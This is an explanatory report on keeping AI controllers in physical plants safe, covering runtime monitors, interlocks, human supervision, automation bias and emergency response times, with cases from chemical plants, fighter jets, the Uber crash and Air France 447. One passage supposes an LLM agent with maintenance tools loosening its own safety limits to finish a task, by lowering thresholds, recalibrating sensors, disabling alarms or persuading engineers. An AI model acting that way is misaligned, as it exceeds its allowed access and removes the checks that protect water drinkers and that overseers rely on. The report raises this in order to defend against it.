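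One of the plant's staff, interviewed in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, said they hadn't worried because the plant has safety instruments and they could stop the AI and return to normal control. During the 35 days, nervous operators phoned several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. The AI keeps the column within five per cent of its target level.

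ENEOS Materials formally adopted the controller in March 2023, after almost a year of testing. During the test, outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C and the AI used 40 per cent less steam than manual control, according to Yokogawa (2023). Yokogawa also reported that the same AI model could stay in use after the plant was modified during a maintenance shutdown. But the later interviews describe a new, more stable version that started in April 2022, after that shutdown. Both accounts could be true if the engineers replaced a version that still worked. Either way, the year's record covers more than one version.

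One staff member put the AI's reliability at 100 per cent, but by the rule of three, a year without a failure rules out only failure rates above about one every four months. The trial is good evidence that the AI can control these valves well and save energy, but the case that it does so safely depends mostly on the interlocks. Neither announcement reports how often the interlocks had to intervene, which would show how much the plant relied on them.

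Yokogawa has since installed several agents of the same type at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where they control the removal of acidic gases. After simulator training, they were introduced in three phases, and they run within a control system that keeps the plant's existing safety functions. According to Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025), the plant used 10 to 15 per cent less steam and amine, the chemical that absorbs the gases, in early results, but the detailed evaluation was still under way.

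Borouge, a petrochemical company in Abu Dhabi, and Honeywell, a US supplier of control systems, piloted an AI agent at Borouge's Ruwais site. According to *Industrial AI Is Ready for More Authority* (Ford, 2026), written for Honeywell, the agent found and corrected abnormal situations with minimal oversight from operators. Borouge's own announcement, carried by Zawya, describes a proof of concept in a live production environment that followed trials in 2025. It reports only potential benefits, which Indian Chemical News (2026) lists as up to 20 per cent more efficiency, 20 per cent less downtime and up to 15 per cent lower operating costs.

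Honeywell (2026) put the technology on sale in the third quarter of the year. Honeywell reports that, in several pilots, the platform predicted alarms five to ten minutes ahead on average. The announcement doesn't say how long the Ruwais pilot lasted, how often the agent was wrong or which protections stayed in place, so outsiders can't use it to judge how safe the agent was.

An agent's effect on a plant's layers of protection also depends on its job. The Yokkaichi controller does ordinary control, while the Ruwais agent took over some of the response when ordinary control goes wrong. If operators come to rely on such an agent, the agent and the operators can't count as two independent layers.

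### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The longest record of a monitor that overrules an unverified controller comes from fighter aircraft. According to DefenceTalk, US Air Force pilots flew working F-16s into the ground 34 times between 1992 and 2004, killing 24 people. In late 2014, the Air Force began fitting F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up hard, without asking the pilot.

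In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The pilot did not respond to cockpit warnings or three radio calls from the instructor, but the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

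The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. The laboratory also says the system can prevent 98 per cent of fatal ground collisions. *Auto GCAS*, from the manufacturer Lockheed Martin, gives slightly higher figures of 12 aircraft and 13 pilots saved, possibly because it is more recent.

Auto GCAS follows fixed rules, and the unverified controller it overrules is a person. Its record shows that a simple monitor with a single preset manoeuvre can prevent crashes that warnings don't. It doesn't show that such a monitor would be enough for an AI pilot, which might fly towards the ground far more often than people do, and in ways the monitor's designers never tested.

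### Hazards that nobody listed

A monitor enforces only the limits its designers wrote down. At the water plant, all three limits concern chlorine. Chlorine reacts with organic matter in the water to form by-products that are harmful over time. If the model raised the dose to make up for the organic matter, the analyser could read an ideal 0.75 while the by-products built up. Similarly, the stopping-distance rule keeps the robot from hitting a pallet, but a tall load could still topple onto someone when the robot brakes.

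Some unlisted hazards come from the backup itself. The designers of Auto GCAS ranked its requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, and only then prevent collisions. For example, the system must not pull up during a landing or while the aircraft is connected to a refuelling tanker, and someone had to anticipate each of these exceptions.

The list is harder to complete when the AI works in a less controlled setting. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that a system in the open world often can't match everything it senses to a concept its designers defined. They want the system's components to report "unknown" then, instead of making a confident guess, so that a monitor can respond. This helps with objects the system fails to recognise, but not with hazards that none of its sensors can detect.

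### A monitor that shares the AI's sensor

The robot's monitor refused the move because it had data showing that only 0.8 metres were reliably clear. If an old map shows three metres of empty aisle, the formula still gives 0.95 metres, but the monitor allows the move. In Barak Or's account of this failure, the planner proposes a shortcut through the aisle and the low-level controller accepts it, because both use the same map. No part of the system reports a fault.

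Engineers can account for a monitor's random errors. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* describes a method by Kaczmarek that uses a monitor's delays and its measured rates of missed dangers and false alarms to put an upper bound on the risk. The method doesn't help when someone deliberately corrupts the monitor's measurements, because the error rates measured in tests no longer apply. A fault in a sensor that the monitor shares with the AI causes a similar problem, because the monitor then fails in the same cases as the AI.

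The water company can reduce the risk by giving the analyser a different type of sensor, at a different point in the pipe, with its own maintenance schedule. A failed analyser should remove the model from control, just as a bad reading would. Auto GCAS turns itself off if a system it depends on fails, which makes sense because a trained pilot is normally flying the aircraft. If the analyser only turned itself off, the model would stay in control without a safeguard.

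### Equipment that cannot simply stop

A warehouse robot's backup only has to brake. For vehicles that can't stop, Hobbs and colleagues describe alternatives such as flying an aeroplane in a circle or moving a spacecraft to a safe orbit. These backups keep the vehicle safe for a while, but an aeroplane can circle only until its fuel runs out. They also depend on working engines, sensors and controls, so a fault in any of them can disable the AI and its backup together.

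A recovery may also be only the first step. After Auto GCAS pulled the student's F-16 out of its dive, the aircraft still needed a pilot, and the student was regaining consciousness. An AI-flown aircraft would need a backup that could land it. That backup would be much more complex than one that performs a single manoeuvre, so it is harder to argue that engineers can easily verify it.

Limits can also conflict. Suppose a drone is about to hit the ground and also about to leave its permitted area. One design handles the most urgent danger first, as a human pilot would, and may let the drone cross the boundary while it climbs. A design that handles both limits together might find a manoeuvre that satisfies both, but costs more and takes longer to develop.

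### Needless interventions

Operators may soon turn off a monitor that intervenes too often. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots switch Auto GCAS off. In a 1995 study of how long the system could wait before intervening, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers then counted an intervention as justified only if less than 1.5 seconds remained before it would be too late to pull up.

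The balance is reversed for a lift door. Reopening for nobody is a small annoyance, but closing on a person can injure them, so the designers can accept many false alarms.

At the water plant, a needless switch to the fixed dose of 1.5 is harmless on most days, because that dose is about right. During a thaw, it could be dangerous. If the model had correctly raised the dose to 2.25 and a false reading switched it back to 1.5, the water would lose all its chlorine. If one reading in 10,000 were false, the analyser would cause ten or eleven needless switches a year.

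The company could require two bad readings in a row before switching. If the errors were independent, that would cut needless switches to about one in 1,000 years. But the model would set one more dose first, and the worst water after a stuck sensor would be at 0.51 instead of 0.53, leaving almost no margin for measurement errors. The company could regain some margin by lowering the rate limit further, but then the model would respond even more slowly to a storm.

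### Agents that can change their own limits

All of this assumes that the AI can't alter the limits. The dosing model can't, because its only output is a number, but an LLM agent with maintenance tools might be able to. If the company asked such an agent to reduce needless switches at the plant, the agent could do so by lowering the analyser's lower limit from 0.65 to 0.4. With write access to the setting, it could do this just to complete its task, without any hostile goal.

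An agent can also weaken a limit without changing its setting. It could recalibrate the analyser to read higher, disable an alarm, or edit the simulator that engineers use to choose the limits. It could also write a report that persuades an engineer to relax them. A clamp can't block these actions, because none of them is an unusual dose.

Zheng and colleagues would avoid much of the problem by not letting large models control physical equipment directly. In their design, the models interpret images and suggest plans, and separate software checks the results wherever engineers can state exactly what counts as correct. For example, an agent could propose a new dose schedule, which would be subject to the same cap, rate limit and analyser as any other request.

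If the company gives an agent direct access, the limits should be on hardware that the agent's account can't write to, ideally with a physical key switch that an engineer must turn before anyone can change them. The same protection should cover the analyser's calibration and the logs. The company can test this by logging in with the agent's permissions and trying to change each setting. If any change succeeds, the company should remove that access before the agent runs, because the analyser and the valve were tested on the assumption that their settings would stay the same.

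## Does human supervision catch the AI's mistakes?

The limits on the dosing model still leave gaps, such as a storm that makes the fixed dose wrong or a hazard that nobody listed. The water company could ask its operators to supervise the model and cover those gaps. How well that works during normal operation depends on what the operators have to do and how often the model makes a mistake they need to catch.

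### Approving, watching and auditing

An operator could approve each dose before the pump delivers it, watch the doses and step in when one looks wrong, or review the log afterwards. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish control from oversight. Control aims to prevent failures, in advance or while the system runs. Oversight mostly detects failures, corrects them or gives people a reason to avoid them.

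By these definitions, approving doses is control. Watching them is oversight, and becomes control only when the operator intervenes. An audit is only oversight. It comes too late to protect people who have already drunk the water, but it can stop the same mistake from happening again.

*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) matches these roles to jobs in critical infrastructure. It proposes that people must approve high-consequence decisions, such as restoring service after a failure, and that they monitor steady operation with the power to override. People would have no role in adjustments that take milliseconds. At the water plant, an operator would have to approve opening a bypass valve but would only monitor ordinary doses, stepping in if needed.

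A system can require human approval without being effectively supervised. Manheim and Homewood warn that some systems include a person only as a formality, and weren't built to make use of that person's judgement. They suggest measuring how well supervision works by multiplying its coverage, detection and remediation rates. If an operator reviews every dose, notices half of the bad ones and corrects nine in ten of those, supervision corrects 45 per cent of bad doses (1 × 0.5 × 0.9). A weekly audit might detect many more, but its remediation rate is zero for water that has already left the tank.

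### What a supervisor needs

All these forms of supervision need a person with the right information, competence, authority and time. Manheim and Homewood call the ability to detect failures the fundamental requirement. *From model failure to system harm*, a 2026 paper on AI in healthcare, cites similar work on clinicians, who need not only to be present but also to have the knowledge, mental space and authority to intervene.

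Like a monitor, the operator at the water plant needs information from a source other than the model's own sensor. The operator also has to know roughly what dose the day's water needs.

Authority can be less clear in practice than in the procedures, as the nervous operators' phone calls at Yokkaichi suggest. Time is the easiest condition to meet here because the operator usually has hours to respond to a problem with the tank, though other equipment allows only minutes or seconds.

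A company can also lose one of these conditions without changing the software. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a self-driving car whose safety plan assumes someone in the car can take over in heavy rain. The plan fails if the company starts using the car to carry children.

### The ironies of automation

Automation tends to weaken these conditions. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the operator's contribution may be. Bainbridge was writing mainly about process plants, whose designers automated the tasks they could specify and left the operator with the rest, including the rare and difficult faults.

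The operator's remaining job is mostly to watch, and people do this badly. Bainbridge cites experiments from around 1950 showing that even highly motivated people can't maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Managers sometimes make operators write down readings to keep them alert, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails.

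Supervision is also difficult if the company bought the model because it sets doses better than the operators do, since they must then judge decisions that are supposed to be better than their own. Bainbridge concludes that they can only check whether the computer's decisions look broadly acceptable.

A good controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it. Suppose the chlorine pump slowly wears out and delivers less than the dose the model sets. The model raises the setting to compensate, so the analyser keeps reading an ideal 0.75 milligrams per litre and the screen looks normal until the setting reaches the dose cap. An operator dosing by hand would probably have noticed having to turn the pump up week after week. Bainbridge proposes that the automatic system monitor its own settings for unusual movements. At the plant, this could be an alarm that sounds when the dose setting is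 unusually high for that kind of water.

Bainbridge's paper argues from experience and a few earlier studies, and it gives no effect sizes. The NTSB, which investigates transportation accidents in the US, later reviewed research on automation complacency, or paying too little attention to an automated system, typically because it rarely fails. Researchers have found it in simulated industrial monitoring and in air traffic control. They have also found that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare, so each improvement in the dosing model could make its operators worse at supervising it.

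### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car run by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, where there was no crossing. The car was travelling at about 45 miles an hour, and an employee sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last six seconds before the crash from the car's data and an inward-facing camera.

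| Seconds before impact | Self-driving system | Driver |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected the pedestrian and classified her as a vehicle | Had just looked down at the centre console |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switched between "other", "vehicle" and "bicycle", and predicted that she would stay out of the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classified her as an unknown object partly in its lane and planned to steer around her | Looking down |
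| 1.2 | Detected an emergency and began a one-second suppression of braking | Looked up about a second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengaged when the driver turned the wheel | Began to steer |

Each time Uber's driving system changed its classification of the pedestrian, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing the road. Uber's engineers also hadn't designed it to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks.

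The car's developers had added a one-second delay before hard braking because they feared that false alarms would make the car brake hard for no reason. The driver was supposed to respond during that second, but the system didn't alert the driver when the delay began. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could prevent the crash, not if it could only make the crash less severe.

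The driver was streaming a television show on a phone and looked down towards it for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

Uber had also turned off the emergency braking that Volvo builds into this car, to avoid possible interference between radars. Five months before the crash, it had stopped putting a second employee in each car. Supervisors rarely reviewed recordings from the inward-facing cameras, although the NTSB noted that regular reviews could have revealed phone use.

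The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of its drivers as contributing causes. The driver broke a company rule against using phones, so the crash is weak evidence of how long a person who is trying to pay attention can keep it up. But the design relied on the driver to respond in an emergency, and Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. A driver who has watched a car handle trip after trip has little reason to expect an emergency on the next one.

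When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second employee back in each car and left Volvo's emergency braking on. It also limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift and added a camera system that alerted the driver and a supervisor whenever the driver looked away for several seconds. The NTSB said these changes began to address the problem, but it had no measurements of how much they improved attention.

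### Approving 288 doses a day

An approval rule at least makes the operator act before each dose. But at 30 seconds per request, approving 288 doses a day would take 2.4 hours, nearly all of it spent on doses that were fine.

Suppose five operators share the work equally and one dose in 10,000 is badly wrong. Each operator handles about 21,000 requests a year, about two of them badly wrong. An operator who approves every request without reading it will be right 99.99 per cent of the time and will finish much sooner. The approval log will look the same as a careful operator's, unless the company also records how long each decision took.

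Manheim and Homewood list alert fatigue, boredom and routine among the ways human control fails. No experiment has measured how quickly operators would stop reading requests about chlorine. But approving these requests is a repetitive task with very rare errors, and research on complacency suggests that people are bad at catching errors in those conditions.

Even operators who read each request may approve a bad one because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. *From model failure to system harm* describes a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which a systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Images explaining the AI's output did not significantly protect the clinicians from its bad advice. The dosing model could mislead operators in the same way, because a clear graph of readings from a stuck sensor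 would make the wrong dose look well supported.

### Losing the skill to take over

An operator who notices a mistake must also be able to set the dose by hand. Bainbridge points out that physical skills fade without use, particularly the sense of how large a correction to make and when. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, but one who is out of practice tends to overshoot in one direction and then the other, and can't easily tell whether the plant or the last correction caused the problem.

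Knowledge fades too, and an operator who has only been watching lacks the feel for the plant that comes from running it. Bainbridge notes that operators of manual plants may arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to develop that feel. Someone taking over from an automatic system may have no time to prepare, and usually takes over when something has already gone wrong. Early automated plants could rely on operators who had once run them by hand, but later operators won't have had that experience.

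People often cite the crash of Air France flight 447 as an example of faded manual flying skill. On 1 June 2009, the Airbus A330 was flying on autopilot from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet. Ice crystals probably blocked its airspeed probes, so the readings disagreed and the autopilot disconnected, according to the French investigators' findings quoted in AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012). The investigators also blamed "inappropriate control inputs that destabilized the flight path".

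The BEA's investigation found that the co-pilot who took the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and lost speed. A stall warning then sounded continuously for 54 seconds. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. The co-pilot kept pulling it up. All three speed displays matched again about a minute after the autopilot disconnected, but the crew never recovered from the stall. The aircraft hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection, and all 228 people on board died.

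The instruments made the situation harder to understand. As the aircraft fell at a very steep angle to the air, the speed readings became invalid and the stall warning stopped. When the co-pilot later pushed the nose down, which was the right response, the readings became valid again and the warning restarted.

BEA's records of the crew are consistent with faded skill but don't prove it. The co-pilot at the controls had flown 368 hours in the previous six months but had made only 16 landings, about one for every 23 hours. Presumably the autopilot flew most of that time. But he had trained in a simulator for unreliable speed readings four months before the accident. False speed readings and a warning that stopped at the wrong moment might have confused even a pilot in excellent practice.

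The autopilot was not a learned controller, and its disconnection at least alerted the crew that they had to fly. The dosing model would give no such warning if its sensor stuck at a normal value.

### When people and AI do better together

Even an alert and practised supervisor may not improve on the AI. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports differences as Hedges' g, the number of standard deviations between two averages.

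| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

In one of these experiments, people identified birds in photographs with 81 per cent accuracy and an AI did so with 73 per cent, while together they reached 90 per cent. When the same team asked people to spot fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time and the AI 73 per cent, but together they were right only 69 per cent of the time. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. In more than 95 per cent of the combinations they analysed, a person made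 the final decision.

A water company would normally let a model control the dose only if the model was better than its operators, but in the experiments, that was when a human decision-maker made the results worse. On average, neither telling people how confident the AI was nor explaining its output made a significant difference.

Results varied widely around the average, and the experiments measured ordinary performance, such as accuracy, more than rare dangerous errors. A supervisor who slightly lowers average accuracy could still be worth having if they prevent one catastrophe. But supervisors also add errors. Suppose the dosing model gives ten or eleven bad doses a year and an operator who reviews every dose stops 80 per cent of them. If the operator also replaces one good dose in 5,000 with a bad one, they stop about eight bad doses a year and add 21.

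In this example, reviewing every dose reduces the number of bad doses only if the operator spoils fewer than about one in 12,500 good doses. Even if the operator spoils more than that, review could still reduce harm if those errors were scattered and the AI errors the operator caught belonged to long runs. To know whether review helps, the company would need to measure how often the operator catches bad doses and how often they spoil good ones.

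Newer work suggests that the experiments may have underestimated people. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. The typical study had one session, about 30 decisions and no practice, and only ten of the papers included conditions in which people were told the right answer afterwards.

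When people got both this feedback and explanations of the AI's output, people and AI together did somewhat better than the better of the two alone (g = +0.30, interval −0.18 to 0.48). When people got explanations without feedback, they and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31, interval −0.48 to −0.11). No study had varied feedback experimentally, so something else about those studies might explain the difference. *From model failure to system harm* cites a 2026 meta-analysis that found that combining people with language models may help on some tasks, but with substantial uncertainty overall.

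The water plant could give its operators unusually good feedback, because the downstream analyser measures the result of every dose half an hour later. But the analyser can't show what a rejected dose would have done, and operators would learn little about badly wrong doses from two examples a year.

### What people notice and sensors miss

The best argument for supervision is that people know things the AI cannot measure. A farmer might phone the water plant to report a chemical spill upstream, or an operator might know that a contractor is working on the chlorine line that afternoon. The AI's sensors would not detect the spill or the work until the water changed.

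Large infrastructure operators expect to have people supervise AI systems. For *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, Mussi, Metelli and colleagues worked with the companies that run power grids, railways and air traffic. In one railway design, an AI proposes new schedules after a disruption, and people check them against priorities and context that the AI doesn't have. Power grid operators also have to allow for protests, fires and major events such as the Olympics. These are planned uses, so they don't yet show how often people would catch a bad proposal.

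Engineers often treat variation in human behaviour as a source of error to suppress with procedures and automation. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that this variation is also indispensable, because few of those procedures would work without it. Similarly, Bainbridge says that written instructions can't cover every possibility, so companies expect operators to fill in the gaps.

Accident records probably understate the value of supervision, because a successful intervention often leaves nothing to investigate. In an earlier incident in Uber's test programme, an oncoming vehicle entered the test car's lane. The driver took control, steered away and hit a parked car. This counts as a crash in the records, although the outcome could have been much worse without the driver's intervention.

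This argument supports letting people add what they know, without requiring them to approve every dose. An operator who hears about a spill should be able to switch the model off, change its limits or order a water test immediately. They are unlikely to know anything useful about most of the day's 288 doses.

### Fewer and better-chosen requests

The water company could send the operator only the doses most likely to be wrong. In the earlier test of 1,000 decisions, the model's confidence scores separated right doses from wrong ones fairly well. The table shows how three possible rules for choosing which doses to send would have performed in that test, again counting near misses as wrong.

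| Doses sent to the operator | Requests a day | Share of requests that are wrong | Share of all wrong doses that the operator sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 288 | 16% | 100% |
| Confidence below 95% | 86 | 30% | 57% |
| Confidence below 80% | 29 | 55% | 34% |

The operator receives 29 requests a day, and more than half are for wrong doses, so there is good reason to read each one. But two thirds of the wrong doses never reach the operator, including any that a stuck sensor caused and the model scored at 95 per cent confidence. The company should therefore also refer doses to the operator for reasons unrelated to the model's confidence, such as a disagreement between two sensors, unusually cloudy water or a large change since the previous hour.

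How the plant asks for an operator's judgment matters as much as how often it asks. To reduce automation bias, the plant could have the operator enter a dose before seeing the model's. That is practical 29 times a day but hardly 288 times. People can still answer a well-chosen question wrongly, as happened with the Waymo car and the school bus.

The operator or an auditor should also check a few randomly chosen doses. These checks would show how often the model is wrong when it is confident, which the company can't learn from referred doses alone.

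### Planted errors

The company can measure how often its operators catch mistakes by planting some. Software would occasionally show the operator a badly wrong dose for approval, and would stop the dose from reaching the pump if the operator approved it. One planted error a day would give the company 365 tests a year. If the operators caught 80 per cent of them, the margin of error would be about four percentage points either way. If the company used only the year's ten or eleven real errors, the margin would be about 25 points.

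Planted errors could also keep operators alert. Under the rule that sends them every dose, operators would see an error in about one in 288 requests instead of one in 10,000. If this made them more alert, the measured catch rate would apply only while the tests continued. Bainbridge warns against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators will stop trusting the computer. The company could reduce that risk by telling the operator straight after each test that the error was planted, but whether this would be enough is an open question.

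The tests must use errors like the ones that matter. A good test would replay the readings from a stuck sensor, along with a dose that looks sensible given those readings. A dose ten times too high is a worse test, because it is easy to spot and the dose cap would stop it anyway. If operators approve nearly all of the sensible-looking doses, more training probably won't help, and the company should give them a reading from a second sensor.

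A high catch rate would support only a modest safety claim. If operators catch 30 planted errors in a row, the rule of three gives about 95% confidence that they miss fewer than one in ten. One in ten is also the lowest failure rate that the safety standard normally lets designers claim for an alarm that relies on a human response.

### Regular manual operation

To slow the loss of skill, Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. At the water plant, this would lead to more bad doses if the operators are less accurate than the model. Suppose an operator gets one dose in 1,000 badly wrong and the model one in 10,000. An hour of manual dosing in each of three daily shifts would cover an eighth of all doses and roughly double the number of bad ones, from ten or eleven a year to about 22.

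An hour's lesson a week for each of the five operators would add only about three bad doses a year. These scattered errors would do little harm if the tank was full and the analyser was working. The company should also stop the lesson when the water is about to change quickly, unless an experienced colleague is supervising.

Practicing manual control on calm days won't prepare operators for a spring thaw. A basic simulator can teach them how the plant behaves during a thaw, and Bainbridge notes that only training for fast, precise reactions requires a highly realistic one. No simulator can include a fault that nobody has thought of, so training also has to cover general methods, such as checking one instrument against another.

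The company can then test the result by switching the model off for a full day, with little warning to the staff, while keeping the outlet valve and alarms active. It should record how long the operators take to bring the chlorine level under steady control. If they need four hours and the tank holds twelve hours' supply, manual dosing is a realistic fallback, at least for the operators on that shift. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the largest investment in operator training.

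## What changes when an incident leaves only minutes or seconds?

Operators can take hours to bring the chlorine level under control by hand if the storage tank is full, but not if it is empty. In an emergency, people have less time than they need and make more mistakes. But the dosing model is also more likely to encounter conditions it was never trained on, because storms, failed sensors and jammed valves are rare in a plant's records.

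### How long people take

The process safety time has to cover the whole response. An instrument must detect the fault, and then a person must notice the alarm, work out what is wrong and act. Suppose the tank is empty, and freshly dosed water takes 30 minutes to reach the analyser and 40 minutes to reach the first homes. If the chlorine pump stops and the automatic outlet valve fails to close, the alarm sounds after 30 minutes, leaving ten. An operator who takes one minute to notice the alarm, six to find the cause and three to close a valve by hand would use all ten, and an operator who was at the far end of the site would be too late.

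A driver may have only seconds to take over from an automated car. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of how long people take to brake, steer or press a button after a warning or a hazard. The average was 2.25 seconds in urgent situations and 3.95 seconds when there was little urgency, probably because drivers use the extra time to check their mirrors and settle into position. At 67 miles an hour, a car travels about 68 metres in 2.25 seconds. Holding a phone or another device added 1.33 seconds on average.

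These averages probably underestimate how long drivers would take on real roads. Nearly all the studies used simulators, and most tested the same people several times, which lowers the average because people responded about a second faster on their second takeover than on their first. A fast response can also be a bad one. In some studies, drivers with little time braked or steered dangerously hard. Zhang and colleagues decline to recommend a safe amount of warning because crashes depend on the rare, very slow responses, such as those of a driver who has fallen asleep.

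Nuclear engineers in several countries, including Germany, allow much more time. By convention, their safety analyses assume that operators do nothing useful in the first 30 minutes after a serious fault, so automatic systems have to keep the reactor safe for that long. Crews can often act sooner, but the half-hour gives them time to read the instruments, check the procedures and agree on what has happened. Under this convention, the water company couldn't count its operator's ten-minute response as a safeguard.

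### How a 1 per cent error rate becomes 50 per cent

Engineers also estimate how often operators will make mistakes under pressure. SPAR-H, a method developed for the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, starts from a 1 per cent chance that an operator gets a diagnosis wrong and a 0.1 per cent chance of a slip in a simple action, such as turning a dial. "Diagnosis" here covers all the thinking involved. The analyst then multiplies each rate by factors for eight conditions, including the available time, stress, training and the quality of the procedures.

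The operator at the water plant has only as much time as the task requires, which counts as "barely adequate" and multiplies the diagnosis error rate by ten. Extreme stress, the level at which most people's performance collapses, multiplies it by five.

| Conditions | Calculation | Chance of a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Enough time, ordinary stress | 0.01 | 1% |
| Enough time, extreme stress | 0.01 × 5 | 5% |
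| Barely enough time, ordinary stress | 0.01 × 10 | 10% |
| Barely enough time, extreme stress | 0.01 × 10 × 5 | 50% |

If the operator had even less time than the task requires, SPAR-H would put the chance of failure at 100 per cent.

The 50 per cent estimate may count the same problem twice. In *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance*, Whaley, Kelly and colleagues (2011) tell analysts to apply two penalties only if each condition would impair the operator on its own. The estimate should be 10 per cent if the operator is stressed only because there are ten minutes left, but 50 per cent may be fair if the operator also fears that people are already drinking untreated water. The guide reserves high and extreme stress ratings for situations that operators have neither experienced nor trained for, so a company that rehearses this emergency could reasonably claim the lower figure.

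The arithmetic is also rougher than it looks. If the fault were highly complex, another factor of five would bring the estimate to 250 per cent, which is impossible. With three or more adverse conditions, SPAR-H therefore uses the formula

P = 0.01M / (0.01(M − 1) + 1),

where M is the product of the multipliers. With M = 250, P is 72 per cent. But if the analyst applied the same formula to the two conditions at the water plant, where M = 50, the result would be 34 per cent instead of 50.

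Nobody has validated such estimates closely. The multipliers come largely from older methods and expert judgement, not from counts of real emergencies. In an international study at a reactor simulator in Halden, Norway, teams of analysts predicted how 14 crews would perform, and different teams gave very different probabilities for the same task. The crews' results were also a weak check, because even if all 14 crews succeed at a task, the true failure rate could still be as high as 19 per cent. The NRC has since gathered data from simulators, real operations and experiments to support a newer method, but the data still include expert judgement.

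An operator with no time to spare will often fail, and more time or better training would help. It would be a mistake to give a model control just because its estimated error rate is 40 per cent and the operator's is 50.

### Wrong advice under time pressure

The operator might use an AI system's advice to diagnose the problem faster. Good advice helps, but people in a hurry may also be more willing to accept bad advice.

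*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 316 volunteers chose medicines for imaginary sick aliens by working through lists of rules. The AI recommended the best medicine 60 per cent of the time, a second-best one 20 per cent and a wrong one 20 per cent. Half the volunteers had an on-screen timer that suggested a minute per puzzle. Some participants saw the AI's advice at once, and others had to give their own answer first.

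| Condition | Timer | Bad advice followed | Seconds per puzzle | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | No | – | 86 | 66% |
| No advice | Yes | – | 44 | 51% |
| Advice shown at once | No | 41% | 76 | 77% |
| Advice shown at once | Yes | 59% | 41 | 74% |
| Own answer first | No | 36% | 79 | 79% |
| Own answer first | Yes | 44% | 55 | 76% |

When people saw the advice at once, the timer made them follow bad advice much more often, but they were still far more accurate than people who had the timer but no advice. "Bad advice" here includes suggestions of the second-best medicines, which earned half marks for accuracy. Having people answer before they saw the advice seemed to protect them from some of the bad advice, but added 14 seconds per puzzle.

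An earlier experiment by the same team, with 159 people, found no clear effect of time pressure. Each person worked both with and without the timer. They followed bad advice 51 per cent of the time without it and 56 per cent with it, a difference that could be chance. People who worked with the timer first kept up the same pace after it was removed, which may have hidden an effect.

Results from experts are mixed too. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate. Half of the images had a time limit. Wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in about 7 per cent of the estimates made with AI. The time limit didn't make this more frequent, but it did seem to make the resulting errors larger. An earlier report of the experiment, *Automation Bias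 in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), gives an average error of 28 percentage points with the time limit and 19 without it, though there were only 38 such cases in all.

People tend to accept wrong advice that matches their own wrong answer. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) reports that this tendency appeared weaker when the pathologists worked under a time limit. They relied more on the AI in general, so whether it agreed with them mattered less.

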